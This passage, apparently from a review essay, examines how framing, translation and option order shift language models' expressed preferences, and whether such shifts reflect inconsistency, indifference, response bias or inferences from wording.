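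Some of the general questions don't ask about the model's preferences. For example, GPT-4.1 answered yes when asked whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, which is an opinion about people in general. In other prompts, the model played a character. As Peter, who earns $80,000, it preferred the very attractive Flora, who earns $70,000, to the average-looking Veronica, who earns $90,000. As Kate, who has the same looks and income as Peter, it preferred the average-looking David, who earns $90,000, to the very attractive Jason, who earns $70,000. The contrast between Peter and Kate is still informative because only the sexes and names differ. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to explain Kate's choice, it gave compatibility as the reason and never mentioned that she was a woman.

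Gu and colleagues call the general answers stated preferences and the concrete choices revealed preferences. By the standards of economics both are stated, because the choices were hypothetical. The study shows that a model's general principles are a poor guide to its answers about particular cases, which matters to anyone who hopes to learn a model's values by asking for them. It doesn't compare models' answers with their actions. The experiment by Wang and colleagues came closer to that, because models had to carry out the task they picked.

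### The same outcomes as gains or losses

Some of the largest shifts have appeared in experiments that do describe the same outcomes in different words. Chandramouli and Gernand ran six models on four topics: an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model chose the sure option under loss wording than under gain wording, by the number of information cards it could open first.

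| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, every model shifted towards the gamble when the outcomes were described as losses, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. Cards usually narrowed the gap between the two descriptions, but part of the narrowing may be unrelated to the wording, because most cards favoured the sure option under either description and the prompt without cards had a different format.

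The size of the effect also varied with wording. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, with the same numbers and the same gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap differed between these versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A framing test that uses only one wording can therefore give a badly misleading estimate of how sensitive a model is. With cards, nearly all of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, the outbreak in which 400 people "will die".

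People seem less sensitive than these models. Among the 198 students in the same study, the gap was 19 points in decisions made with no more than one card, though the students always saw the gain scenarios first, and the gain and loss scenarios covered different topics. Ge and colleagues also found that presenting a gamble in terms of gains or losses affected people much less than it affected conversational models.

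None of the six models in the table used a reasoning step, and newer models may do better. Zhang and colleagues tested more recent ones on 240 scenarios in which someone asks whether to go ahead with a treatment, an investment, a course or a legal claim. Switching between gain and loss wording changed the category of advice in 63.3% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chance accounts for little of this, since in a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed 7.1% of the time when the prompt was the same and 34.3% of the time between the two framings.

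Of the 2,153 changes of category, 98.1% went into or out of "uncertain". In 1,301 cases, the most common change, the answer was "uncertain" under gain wording and "no" under loss wording. In another 681, it was "yes" under gain wording and "uncertain" under loss wording. So loss wording made the models more cautious here, whereas in the reserve fund example it made them gamble. Both results would follow if models move away from whichever option the wording ties most firmly to a loss. That is the sure option in the fund example, where $400,000 is "lost for certain", and the action itself in the advice scenarios, where only acting has a stated chance of failure.

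When the prompt gave both probabilities, the rate at which the model's advice changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when one prompt was repeated. Telling the model to work out the other probability itself and base its advice on both lowered the rate only to 22.8%. This is one reason to suspect that part of the effect comes from the information in each wording.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Ge and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to framing. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ge and colleagues placed it among the stable reasoning models, but its advice changed category in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' cases.

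The explanation may lie in what Ge and colleagues counted as consistent. Their formula scores a model as fully consistent if it prefers one option among gains and the opposite option among losses. That makes sense if the loss version turns every prize into a loss of the same size. Suppose the choice is between a sure $60 and a 70% chance of $100. An agent that cares only about the average payoff takes the gamble when the amounts are gains, because $70 is more than $60, and takes the sure $60 loss when they are losses. But winning $60 and losing $60 are different outcomes. If the gambles had this form, the study shows that reasoning models reliably calculate averages for both gains and losses. It doesn't show whether they would choose the same option when one outcome is described in two ways, and the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that they often don't when the answer can't be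 calculated.

A model can also keep making the same choice while the probabilities it gives the options change, so counting only choices can miss a framing effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examined Jev, a model that returns probabilities along with its choice between a sure outcome and a gamble of equal expected value. In an edited version of the framing problem, all 1,000 responses favoured the sure outcome, whatever the frame or the order. Yet the probability Jev gave the gamble was 10.7 percentage points lower on average under loss wording. People typically shift towards the gamble under loss wording, as Jev did in the original version of the problem.

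### The same choice in several languages

Translation tests give more mixed results than the GPT-4o correlations would suggest. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on questions from Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions, Claude on 93.8%, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure excludes the 42% of questions it refused to answer. If those refusals counted as no, the figure would be about 48%.

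A model that mostly gives one answer will often agree across languages by chance. Grok gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of the questions, but it voted no at least 83% of the time in each language. Even if its answers were unrelated across languages, all four would match about 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 split its votes almost evenly in each language, so its chance agreement is only about 13%. Its actual agreement score is therefore strong evidence that it applies the same preferences, or at least the same way of arriving at an answer, in all four languages.

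Not all strong models are this steady on harder questions. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), eight models answered 18 forced-choice dilemmas about values, first in the original language and then in English translation. Choice probabilities moved by about 0.20 on average, and between two and six of the 18 preferences flipped, depending on the model. The differences between the models largely remained. A researcher could therefore use either language to find out which of two models leans further in some direction, but a model's choice in a given dilemma can depend on the language.

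A poor translation could cause such flips by changing the question. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) examined this for moral judgements and found that translations largely preserved the meaning. It concluded that neither translation nor a dataset's original language could explain why models judged differently across languages. The models' reasoning differed less between languages than their verdicts did, and the models tended to match human judgements best in English. This suggests that a model might understand a situation less well in some languages and so give a different verdict without having different values.

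### Coherent in each frame, inconsistent across them

Utilities can correlate highly across wordings and languages even when choices shift this much. For example, suppose a model has the following utilities for four outcomes in two frames.

| Outcome | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| y | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two lists correlate at about 0.997, yet the model prefers x to y in the first frame and y to x in the second. Neither frame contains a cycle, so the model has within-frame coherence. It lacks cross-frame coherence because no single ranking can fit both preferences.

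The average is also coherent. It ranks w first, x and y equal, and z last, although the model has this ranking in neither frame. If the utilities of x and y vary from run to run with a variance of 0.005 each, then by the Thurstonian formula the model picks x over y 84% of the time in the first frame and 16% in the second. Researchers who pool the answers get 50% and record indifference. The fitted utilities will have no cycles and will predict the pooled choices very well. A good fit to averaged data therefore cannot show that a model has the same preferences in every frame. To find out, researchers have to fit each frame separately and compare the rankings pair by pair.

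Mazeika and colleagues did fit their variations separately, but they compared the results by correlation, which mostly reflects outcomes that are far apart in utility. Their list includes a gift of $10 and an asteroid that devastates the Earth, which will stay in the same order under any sensible frame. Outcomes with similar utilities can still change places. If two lists of utilities follow bell curves and correlate at 0.95, about one pair in ten will be in opposite orders, or more than 12,000 pairs for 500 outcomes. Even at 0.99, about one pair in twenty will be.

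For many purposes, single utilities are good enough despite reversals between x and y, because a model that picks the wrong one loses only 0.1 on a scale of 3. But framing experiments deliberately use close calls, with a sure option and a gamble that save about the same number on average, and people tend to ask for advice when they find two options hard to separate. The example also shows that a large shift in choices, from 84% to 16%, can come from a tiny shift in utilities. GPT-4.1 could therefore drop from 100% to 38% on the sure option even if its utilities changed little.

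Researchers can look for several rankings in pooled data if they don't assume there is only one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders. In their statistical model, each answer comes from one of several rankings, drawn at random with fixed weights. For many combinations of language model and task, this predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had nearly five rankings, and Gemma 4 31B as if it had one. When judging which joke was funnier, Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had about three.

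Chawla and colleagues also tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies. If the noise is the same for every item, and x beats y in 90% of runs and y beats z in 60%, then x should beat z in at least 90%. All the models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even with the wording and order fixed. So changes in framing don't account for all the inconsistency, at least in models of up to 35 billion parameters.

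This evidence counts less against the Thurstonian model than it seems to, because that model gives each outcome its own variance. If the utility of z varies a great deal from run to run, x can beat y 95% of the time and z only 70% of the time, even though both results come from a single ranking. No Thurstonian model can produce a true cycle, but GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed one. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

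Two of the four tasks in the study asked about facts rather than taste or morals: which of two American cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Several models seemed to have more than one ranking on these tasks too, and OLMo 3 7B had nearly five for the cities. Competing values cannot explain inconsistent answers about city populations, so finding several rankings in a model's choices does not by itself show that it has several sets of desires.

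## What do option-order effects show?

Swapping the order of two options is about the smallest possible change of frame, since the wording and the outcomes stay the same. Yet a model will sometimes answer "A" both times, picking one outcome in the first order and the other in the second.

If a model picks "A" whichever outcome is listed there, there are three possible explanations. The model may be indifferent between the outcomes and use "A" as a placeholder. It may prefer one of them but have a response bias towards "A" strong enough to hide the preference. Or its preference may change with position, so that it ranks each outcome higher when that outcome comes first. The order affects what the model believes or wants only in this last case.

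### The case for indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the model is indifferent between the options. They asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to receive $3,000 or a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car in both orders. Of these three sums, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders only for the middle one, which is where we would expect a tie.

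Mazeika and colleagues also looked at pairs of outcomes for which a model had no clear favourite across the two orders. On these pairs, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". The team then fitted utilities to the choices of many models, with and without averaging over the two orders. The utilities predicted held-out choices much better with averaging, which treats "A" in both orders as a tie. The team takes this as strong evidence that models have learned to signal neutrality by choosing the same letter in both orders.

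But averaging would also improve the fit if the cause were a response bias, because it cancels a lean towards one position whatever the reason. This is easiest to see in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing an option. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and higher numbers mean a higher chance. Suppose a model's true preference for x over y adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing x, and its bias adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing whichever option comes first. The log-odds of choosing x are then 2.5 when x comes first and −1.5 when it comes second. The table shows how often the model picks x with this bias, with no bias and with a larger one.

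| Bias towards the first option | x listed first | x listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.1% | 50.3% |

With a bias of 2, the average understates the preference for x but still favors it. If the bias works this way, the same is true for every pair, so utilities fitted to the averages will predict new choices better than utilities fitted to uncorrected answers. This can happen even if the model is not indifferent between any two outcomes.

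With a bias of 5, the model would most likely answer "A" in all 20 runs for the pair. Researchers would then record a tie, although the preference is as strong as before. Biases this large do occur. Wang and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.3 70B on professional tasks comes to about 5.5 in log-odds.

A better correction is to average the log-odds instead of the probabilities. In the example, the average of 2.5 and −1.5 is 0.5, which is the true preference. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used this correction when they had 12 models choose between investment portfolios. The method works best when researchers can see the probability of each letter, as they could for the seven open-weight models in that study. If they can see only the model's answers, and all ten are "A", they cannot work out the odds.

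### A slightly better offer

A different experiment, the *small-improvement test*, could separate indifference from a hidden preference by making one option slightly better. Someone who is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,100 to the car, because $3,100 is better than $3,000 and $3,000 is just as good as the car.

The published example leaves the sums between $1,000 and $10,000 largely untested, and a response bias can explain all three of its results. Suppose GPT-4o values the car at $4,000, and listing an option as A affects its choice as much as doubling that option's value. When the money is option A, GPT-4o takes any sum above $2,000. When the car is option A, it takes the money only above $8,000. Between those two sums, it answers "A" in both orders. This hypothetical GPT-4o gives the same answers as the real one at $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, but it prefers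 the car to $3,000 rather than being indifferent between them.

Testing more sums would help show which account is right. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, its answers should stop depending on the order when the sum is slightly higher or lower. If it still answers "A" in both orders at $5,000, it can't be indifferent between the car and each sum unless it also regards $3,000 and $5,000 as equally good.

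A wide range of "A" answers would not prove a response bias, though. Philosophers use small improvements to argue that some options are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music may still be torn after a small rise in lawyers' pay. Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as lacking a strong opinion on the intermediate trade-offs, which fits incomparability and indifference equally well. But incomparable outcomes violate completeness, so we can't represent them by giving both the same utility. Adding a neutral answer, as Khan and colleagues did for nationalities, would not distinguish the two cases, because a model could use it for both.

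Economists have long known the risk of treating inconsistency as indifference. Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that one can always call a reversal a tie, and a cycle a three-way tie, but that this would probably "make indifference all-pervasive". In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) cite this warning and require ties to fit the rest of a person's choices. In their experiment, 308 people chose from each of 15 sets of lotteries five times, and could put off a choice at a small cost. About a quarter made all 75 choices in line with a single ranking, and about half of this group had at least one tie in their ranking. Indifference therefore explains some reversals in people, but only a check against their other choices can show which ones.

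Researchers could run a similar test on language models by setting aside the pairs on which a model repeats a letter, fitting utilities to the rest, and checking whether the two outcomes in each excluded pair get equal utilities. The better fit that Mazeika and colleagues report is a step toward this test, but it doesn't isolate those pairs. Some methods make the problem worse by recording ties for other reasons. Zhou and Ackerman, who also show each pair in both orders, count a reply they can't interpret as half a vote for each outcome, so a refusal looks the same as indifference.

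### Preferences hidden by position

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, looked for hidden preferences by asking the same questions at different temperatures. At a temperature of 0, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so a narrow lead looks the same as a wide one. At a temperature of 1, the answer frequencies show how wide the lead is. Yin and colleagues used this difference to define three classes.

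| Class | Choices at temperature 0 | Choices at temperature 1, both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference | The same option in both orders | That option more than half the time |
| Fragile preference | The same position in both orders | One option more than half the time |
| Indifference | The same position in both orders | Each option half the time |

One study tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on paint colours for a child's room and on job applicants' resumes, with four levels of quality for each. For every model and level, it used two colours of which neither consistently beat the other. At temperature 0, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time for all 12 pairs. At temperature 1, with 600 runs per pair, the models significantly preferred one of the colours in eight of the 12 pairs. The same was true for five of 12 pairs of resumes. In these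 cases, a model at temperature 0 will sometimes choose the option it likes less, just because of that option's position in the list.

Most of these hidden preferences were weak. In five of the eight pairs of colours, the model picked its favourite only 54% to 56% of the time, and the strongest preference was 65%. For most purposes, a 55% preference is close enough to indifference. So the study shows that a model can keep choosing the same position without being indifferent, but not that this often hides strong preferences. Weak preferences are also hard to tell apart from indifference, since the 20 runs per pair that Mazeika and colleagues used could not by themselves distinguish 55% from 50%.

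Yin and colleagues describe the effect as a distortion of preference. In their example, two options are worth 5 and 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2, so whichever option comes first wins. However, the choices would be the same if the 0.2 were a response bias, meaning a push towards a certain reply that leaves the option's value unchanged, instead of a change in preference.

The direction of the bias is more informative because it changed with the quality of the options. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour in 98% of runs when both colours were ideal for a child's room, but in 21% when the choice was between onyx and obsidian. It chose the first resume in 100% of runs for the best applicants and 0% for the weakest. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern for colours, falling from 91% to 2%.

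A habit of writing "A" cannot explain this bias, because the colours had no letters and the model had to name its choice. A fixed convention of naming the first option when indifferent cannot explain it either, because that convention would apply to dark colours too. The bias depends on how good the options are, so the model must have registered their quality before position affected its choice.

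With two options, a model could produce this pattern by taking the first if it is good enough and otherwise taking the second. Its ranking of the options could be the same in both orders. Yin and colleagues suggest instead that models judge options against a reference point learned in training, which inflates good options and penalizes poor ones. In that case, the evaluation itself might change with position. Neither idea easily explains the results with three options, where GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 always chose the middle one of three plain colours.

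### Offering the same option twice

Buchanan and Foster took away any reason to prefer one option. In one of their tests, options A and B were the same portfolio, with the same expected return and the same risk. They scored each model with the index

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two letters. The index is 1 if the model gives both letters the same probability and 0 if it always gives the same letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. GPT-4o scored 0.009, so one letter received more than 99% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000.

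This supports part of Mazeika and colleagues' proposal, because GPT-4o does repeat a letter when it has no reason to prefer either option. But a model that repeats a letter isn't necessarily indifferent, since the same habit could override a weak preference. Buchanan and Foster also counted how often the seven open-weight models chose the same position in both orders when the portfolios differed.

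| The two portfolios | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One has a higher return and a lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also a higher risk | 14% |
| Both have the same utility according to the fitted formula | 42% |

Position never decided the choice when one portfolio was plainly better, and it mattered most when the two were about equal. Buchanan and Foster write that models show this bias only when the portfolios are exactly the same, and that it therefore has no economic consequences. Their figure of 14% for real trade-offs suggests otherwise, at least for those seven models.

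The bias also depends on the prompt and the options. Slightly more neutral instructions lowered Gemma 2 9B's index for identical portfolios from 0.80 to 0.17. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option on one set of portfolio pairs and the second option on randomly drawn pairs. Subtracting a single constant for position, as Wang and colleagues did, will therefore overcorrect some pairs and undercorrect others. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds avoids this problem if the bias for that pair is the same in both orders.

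When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before answering, the position bias grew in all of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds. They suggest that the written reasoning may rationalize the bias. Wang and colleagues found smaller position biases on average in models trained to reason before they answer, so the result may not apply to those models.

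### Position and uncertainty

Order effects also appear in questions of fact, where the model's desires should make no difference. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025), gave five models questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, Gemini 1.5 was right 93% of the time if the correct answer came first and 91% if it came second. Without the passage, the figures were 77% and 61%. Most of the other models also became more sensitive to order when they had less information, though Gemini 2 favoured the second answer without the passage.

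This resembles the portfolio results. A model that doesn't know which answer is correct has a credence of about one half in each, and a model choosing between two similar portfolios gives them about the same utility. In both cases, position has the most influence when the content gives the model little reason to prefer either option. The simplest explanation is a positional bias in how the model answers, which has a visible effect only when nothing outweighs it.

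One of Labruna and colleagues' results may instead reflect the models' beliefs. They showed the models two replies from an online debate and asked which was more persuasive. All five models favoured the second reply. Gemma 3 12B, for example, was right 30% of the time when the more persuasive reply came first and 82% when it came second. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that stronger arguments often come later, as rebuttals of weaker ones. If so, the models are treating position as evidence, and the order changes their beliefs about the replies.

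### Order effects without belief or desire

Order effects between identical options are the clearest ones that need no explanation by belief or desire. When a model chooses between two identical portfolios, anything it could believe about one or want from it applies equally to the other, so only the way it answers can explain the choice.

A bias towards an option's letter rather than its position also belongs here, because the letter gives no information about the outcome. The $3,000 example can't show whether GPT-4o's choices follow the letter or the position, since option A always came first. Researchers disagree about which bias is more common. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, treats the bias as mainly towards the letter. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models numbered lists of possible answers and found that they still favoured the early positions when the numbers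 ran in reverse.

Near-ties probably belong here too, if the effect disappears once one option is clearly better. A training experiment by Buchanan and Foster supports this. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to be almost neutral towards risk, and in one of them they also penalized any lean towards a position. Both versions reached the intended attitude to risk, but the index for identical portfolios was 0.61 without the penalties and 0.99 with them. The two training runs also differed in other ways, but they show that a model can have much the same preferences with or without the position bias.

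Order effects are harder to dismiss when they vary with the quality of the options, or with what an argument's position suggests about it. In those cases, the position the model favours depends partly on the content of the options, or on what the model has learned about such content. A response bias alone doesn't explain why the favoured position would change between good colours and bad ones.

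## Does a change of wording give the model new information?

Swapping the order of two options leaves their descriptions the same, but when the wording changes, a listener can learn something from the speaker's choice of words. If a doctor describes an operation by its death rate rather than its survival rate, the patient may reasonably suspect that the doctor has doubts about it.

This suggests the simplest belief-based explanation of a framing shift. The agent has one set of beliefs and one set of desires, and it updates on what it reads. Because it reads different sentences in the two frames, it ends up with different credences. If "A" is the event that the prompt uses wording A, "B" is the event that it uses wording B, and S is the claim that a gamble will succeed, the agent's credence in success is P(S | "A") in one frame and P(S | "B") in the other. Probability theory doesn't require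 these numbers to be equal, even if A and B describe the same facts, so ordinary updating can produce the shift. An agent with fragmented beliefs, by contrast, could shift even if the two wordings gave it the same information.

### Information leakage

The psychologists Sher and McKenzie (2006) challenged the usual view of framing effects in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. Two statements are logically equivalent if each entails the other. They argued that a framing effect is irrational only if the frames are also *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other.

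Two logically equivalent statements, A and B, can give a listener different information. An experimenter can convey A only by wording it in some way, so participants learn that a speaker said "A", which is a different fact from a speaker saying "B". Suppose speakers are more likely to say "A" when some condition C holds than when it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, P(C | "A") is then greater than P(C | "B"), and if C matters to the choice, a rational listener may choose differently after hearing "A" than after hearing "B".

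One such condition is a *reference point*, the usual or expected level of something. Sher and McKenzie had people roll a six-sided die six times and describe the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of people with a mostly white die said it "came up black three out of six times", compared with 36% of those with a mostly black die. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

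A listener could use this to infer from the wording which kind of die it is. Suppose you think it equally likely that the die is mostly white or mostly black, and you hear that it came up black three times out of six. Your credence that it is mostly white should rise to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If you hear instead that it came up white three times out of six, your credence should fall to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%.

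Listeners do seem to make such inferences. In another experiment, participants had a full glass of water and an empty one. The experimenters asked them to pour water from one to the other and then to set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the glass that had started out full. Questionnaires showed that the participants had not guessed the purpose of the task.

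The same reasoning may explain why people prefer beef that is "75% lean" to beef that is "25% fat". As Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this account, "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean. Two experiments in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017) suggest that such inferences are enough to produce the effect, and that blocking them may remove it.

*From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 participants. Framing effects consistently shrank when the speaker was a competitor rather than a collaborator, but limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the frame only sometimes reduced them. The influence of the speaker's interests would be harder to explain if the wording merely triggered a good or bad feeling.

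### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

The disease problem is harder to explain this way because the descriptions of both programs use the same kind of wording. If "saved" makes a speaker sound hopeful, it should do so for both the gamble and the sure program.

As a first step, Sher and McKenzie, in a 2008 chapter, *Framing Effects and Rationality*, gave people full descriptions of both programs, asked which they preferred, and had them complete sentences describing the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it by the number of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The word "saved" is therefore some evidence that the speaker favours the sure program. However, both groups usually described the gamble as a chance that 600 would be saved and a chance that 600 would die, whereas the standard problem uses one kind of wording throughout.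 In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) accept that the relevance of information leakage to choices like this one is still not well established.

Another proposal, made by the psychologist David Mandel in 2014, is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". Suppose a reader expects 250 survivors under the first wording and 450 deaths under the second, which leaves 150 survivors. The gamble can't be read this way because it saves either all 600 people or nobody, so its average stays at 200 survivors. If the reader values every life equally, they should choose the sure program under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

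Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly" to the numbers, which should remove the effect if he is right. He also asked people how they had understood the numbers. The usual framing effect appeared among those who read them as minimums, but not among those who read them as exact. Anton Kühberger had found in 1995 that the effect disappeared when people were told that, under the sure option, 200 people would be saved and 400 would not.

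But when Data Colada, a blog about research methods, repeated Mandel's experiment, the framing effect remained even with the word "exactly". Kühberger's result also has more than one possible explanation, because his longer description supplies the missing number and mentions both good and bad outcomes. McKenzie and colleagues add that it is implausible that people read "at least" into gambles for money, yet gain and loss wording affects those choices too. The "at least" reading may account for part of the human effect, but probably not all of it.

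Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, questions whether even people who read the numbers as minimums are choosing rationally. One reason for doubt is that the original problem presents the figures as "the exact scientific estimate of the consequences", which gives a careful reader grounds to take 200 as exactly 200.

Kahneman and Tversky replied to such proposals that people often gave conflicting answers even when they saw both versions within a few minutes. When confronted with the conflict, they were typically puzzled and wanted to be consistent, yet were still drawn to both answers. If they had only been drawing sensible inferences from the wording, they should have been able to defend their answers.

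McKenzie and colleagues object that Kahneman and Tversky published only anecdotes about this. They cite a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch of people who had shown the effect on the disease problem. In one of its experiments, 69% agreed afterwards that the two versions should be treated alike, but in another only 47% did. In McKenzie and colleagues' own experiment, people who answered the two versions differently rated doing so 1.3 on average, on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable). These results suggest that many people don't regard the shift as an error. But they don't show that an inference caused the shift, because people can find reasons for a choice after making it.

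### What a prompt can reveal

Language models learn from text whose writers chose their words for reasons, so they could learn what a choice of words tends to imply. The table gives examples of what a model might infer from a change of frame and how a researcher could state that information explicitly in both versions of a prompt.

| Change of frame | Possible inference | What to add to both prompts |
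|---|---|---|
| People saved or people dead | Whether the number is a minimum, and which option the writer favours | That exactly 200 live and 400 die, and that the writer has no favourite |
| Stated odds or a list of past results | How certain the odds are | The exact odds |
| English or French | Where the user lives, and so whom "the president" refers to | The country in question |
| Hiring manager or career coach | What the rating is for | The purpose of the rating |
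| A neutral answer or none | Whether the user wants the model to choose | Whether a tie is acceptable |
| Labels A and B, or Red and Blue | Almost nothing | Nothing |

The list of past results is the clearest case of a rewording that changes the information a model gets. Ge and colleagues sometimes replaced a gamble's stated odds with a simulated history, such as 20 trials of which 15 paid $100. A gamble with a 70% chance of success will typically pay out between 12 and 16 times in 20 trials, so a short history leaves the real odds uncertain. Conversational models chose very differently when shown histories instead of odds, while reasoning models changed less. A cautious agent could also choose differently in the two cases and still have consistent beliefs and desires.

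The other inferences need not affect how a model ranks the outcomes. Knowing that the user speaks French is no reason to value a kayak above a horse. That knowledge could still affect the reply if the model tries to say what would suit the user. Likewise, when a prompt leaves out the neutral answer, an indifferent model may conclude that it has to pick something, which is a belief about the conversation and leaves its beliefs about the two options unchanged.

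Changing the options' labels or adding extra spaces gives the model almost no information about the options or the user, so ordinary updating can't easily explain the shifts in preference that follow. The order of the options may be informative, though, since people sometimes list their favourite first.

*FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, provides some evidence that models draw conclusions from how a question is worded. It keeps the factual evidence fixed but changes whether the question names the correct answer or a wrong one. Models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact, which the paper attributes to reasoning from the question's false presupposition rather than to social pressure from the user. Since both versions included the evidence, a good reasoner would have given the presupposition little weight. Models can therefore treat wording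 as information but give it too much weight.

Zhang and colleagues' advice scenarios leave more room for reasonable inferences. In one, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Someone who mentions the chance of failure may be having doubts. Both versions leave unclear whether failure means breaking even or losing the whole $8,000.

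The models also rated how risky each action was, from 1 to 5. Across all scenarios, their ratings averaged 0.285 points higher under loss wording. The difference was 0.535 when the chance of success was 20% and 0.109 when it was 80%. This suggests that the wording affected the models' assessment of the situation as well as their advice. However, "risk" covers both how likely a bad result is and how bad it would be, so higher ratings don't necessarily mean that the models' beliefs changed.

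### Stating the inferred facts

If wording matters only because it is evidence for some fact C, it should stop mattering once the prompt states C:

P(S | C, "A") = P(S | C, "B")

In the reserve fund example, both prompts could include the gamble's exact odds and the amounts preserved and lost under the sure option, while still describing the options with "preserved" in one prompt and "lost" in the other. Both could also include the fact that a coin flip decided the wording. Randomly chosen words are not evidence about the options, so this would address even inferences the researcher hadn't thought of. If the model believed all this and its preference still shifted, ordinary updating would not explain the shift.

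A search found no experiments that run this test on language models. Zhang and colleagues came close when they stated both probabilities, which removed most of the changes of advice. But they replaced the gain and loss sentences with the same sentence, so the two prompts became identical. Any explanation of framing predicts that the shift will disappear when the wording is the same.

The other remedy kept both wordings but instructed the models to work out the missing probability. Their advice still changed with the wording in more than a fifth of cases, and the average difference in risk ratings fell from 0.363 to 0.154. If the models followed the instruction, the remaining differences can't be due to a failure to work out the other probability. The user's apparent doubts could explain them, although the models were also told to disregard the phrasing.

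Chandramouli and Gernand's information cards described the outcomes in both framings and left the wording of the options unchanged. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could open cards, their framing gaps outside the outbreak scenario were at most 3 percentage points. Ordinary updating predicts such small gaps, but the cards also gave the models new reasons to choose the sure option.

GPT-4o-mini fits the account less well. In two of the four scenarios, the prompt states that the gamble has a 1-in-3 chance of success, so the wording should not affect the model's credence in success. Yet with four cards, its framing gap averaged 66 points across the scenarios. The other two scenarios could account for at most 50 of those points, even if the wording reversed every choice in them. An "at least" reading might explain some of the rest, but a different estimate of the odds could do so only if the model disregarded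 the number in the prompt.

Another result is evidence against information leakage. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on the classic framing problem and found that the framing effect depended on the prompt naming the experiment. With the name included, the model chose the sure option 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording. Naming a framing experiment is good reason to treat the wording as uninformative about the options, so if leakage caused the effect, including the name should make it smaller.

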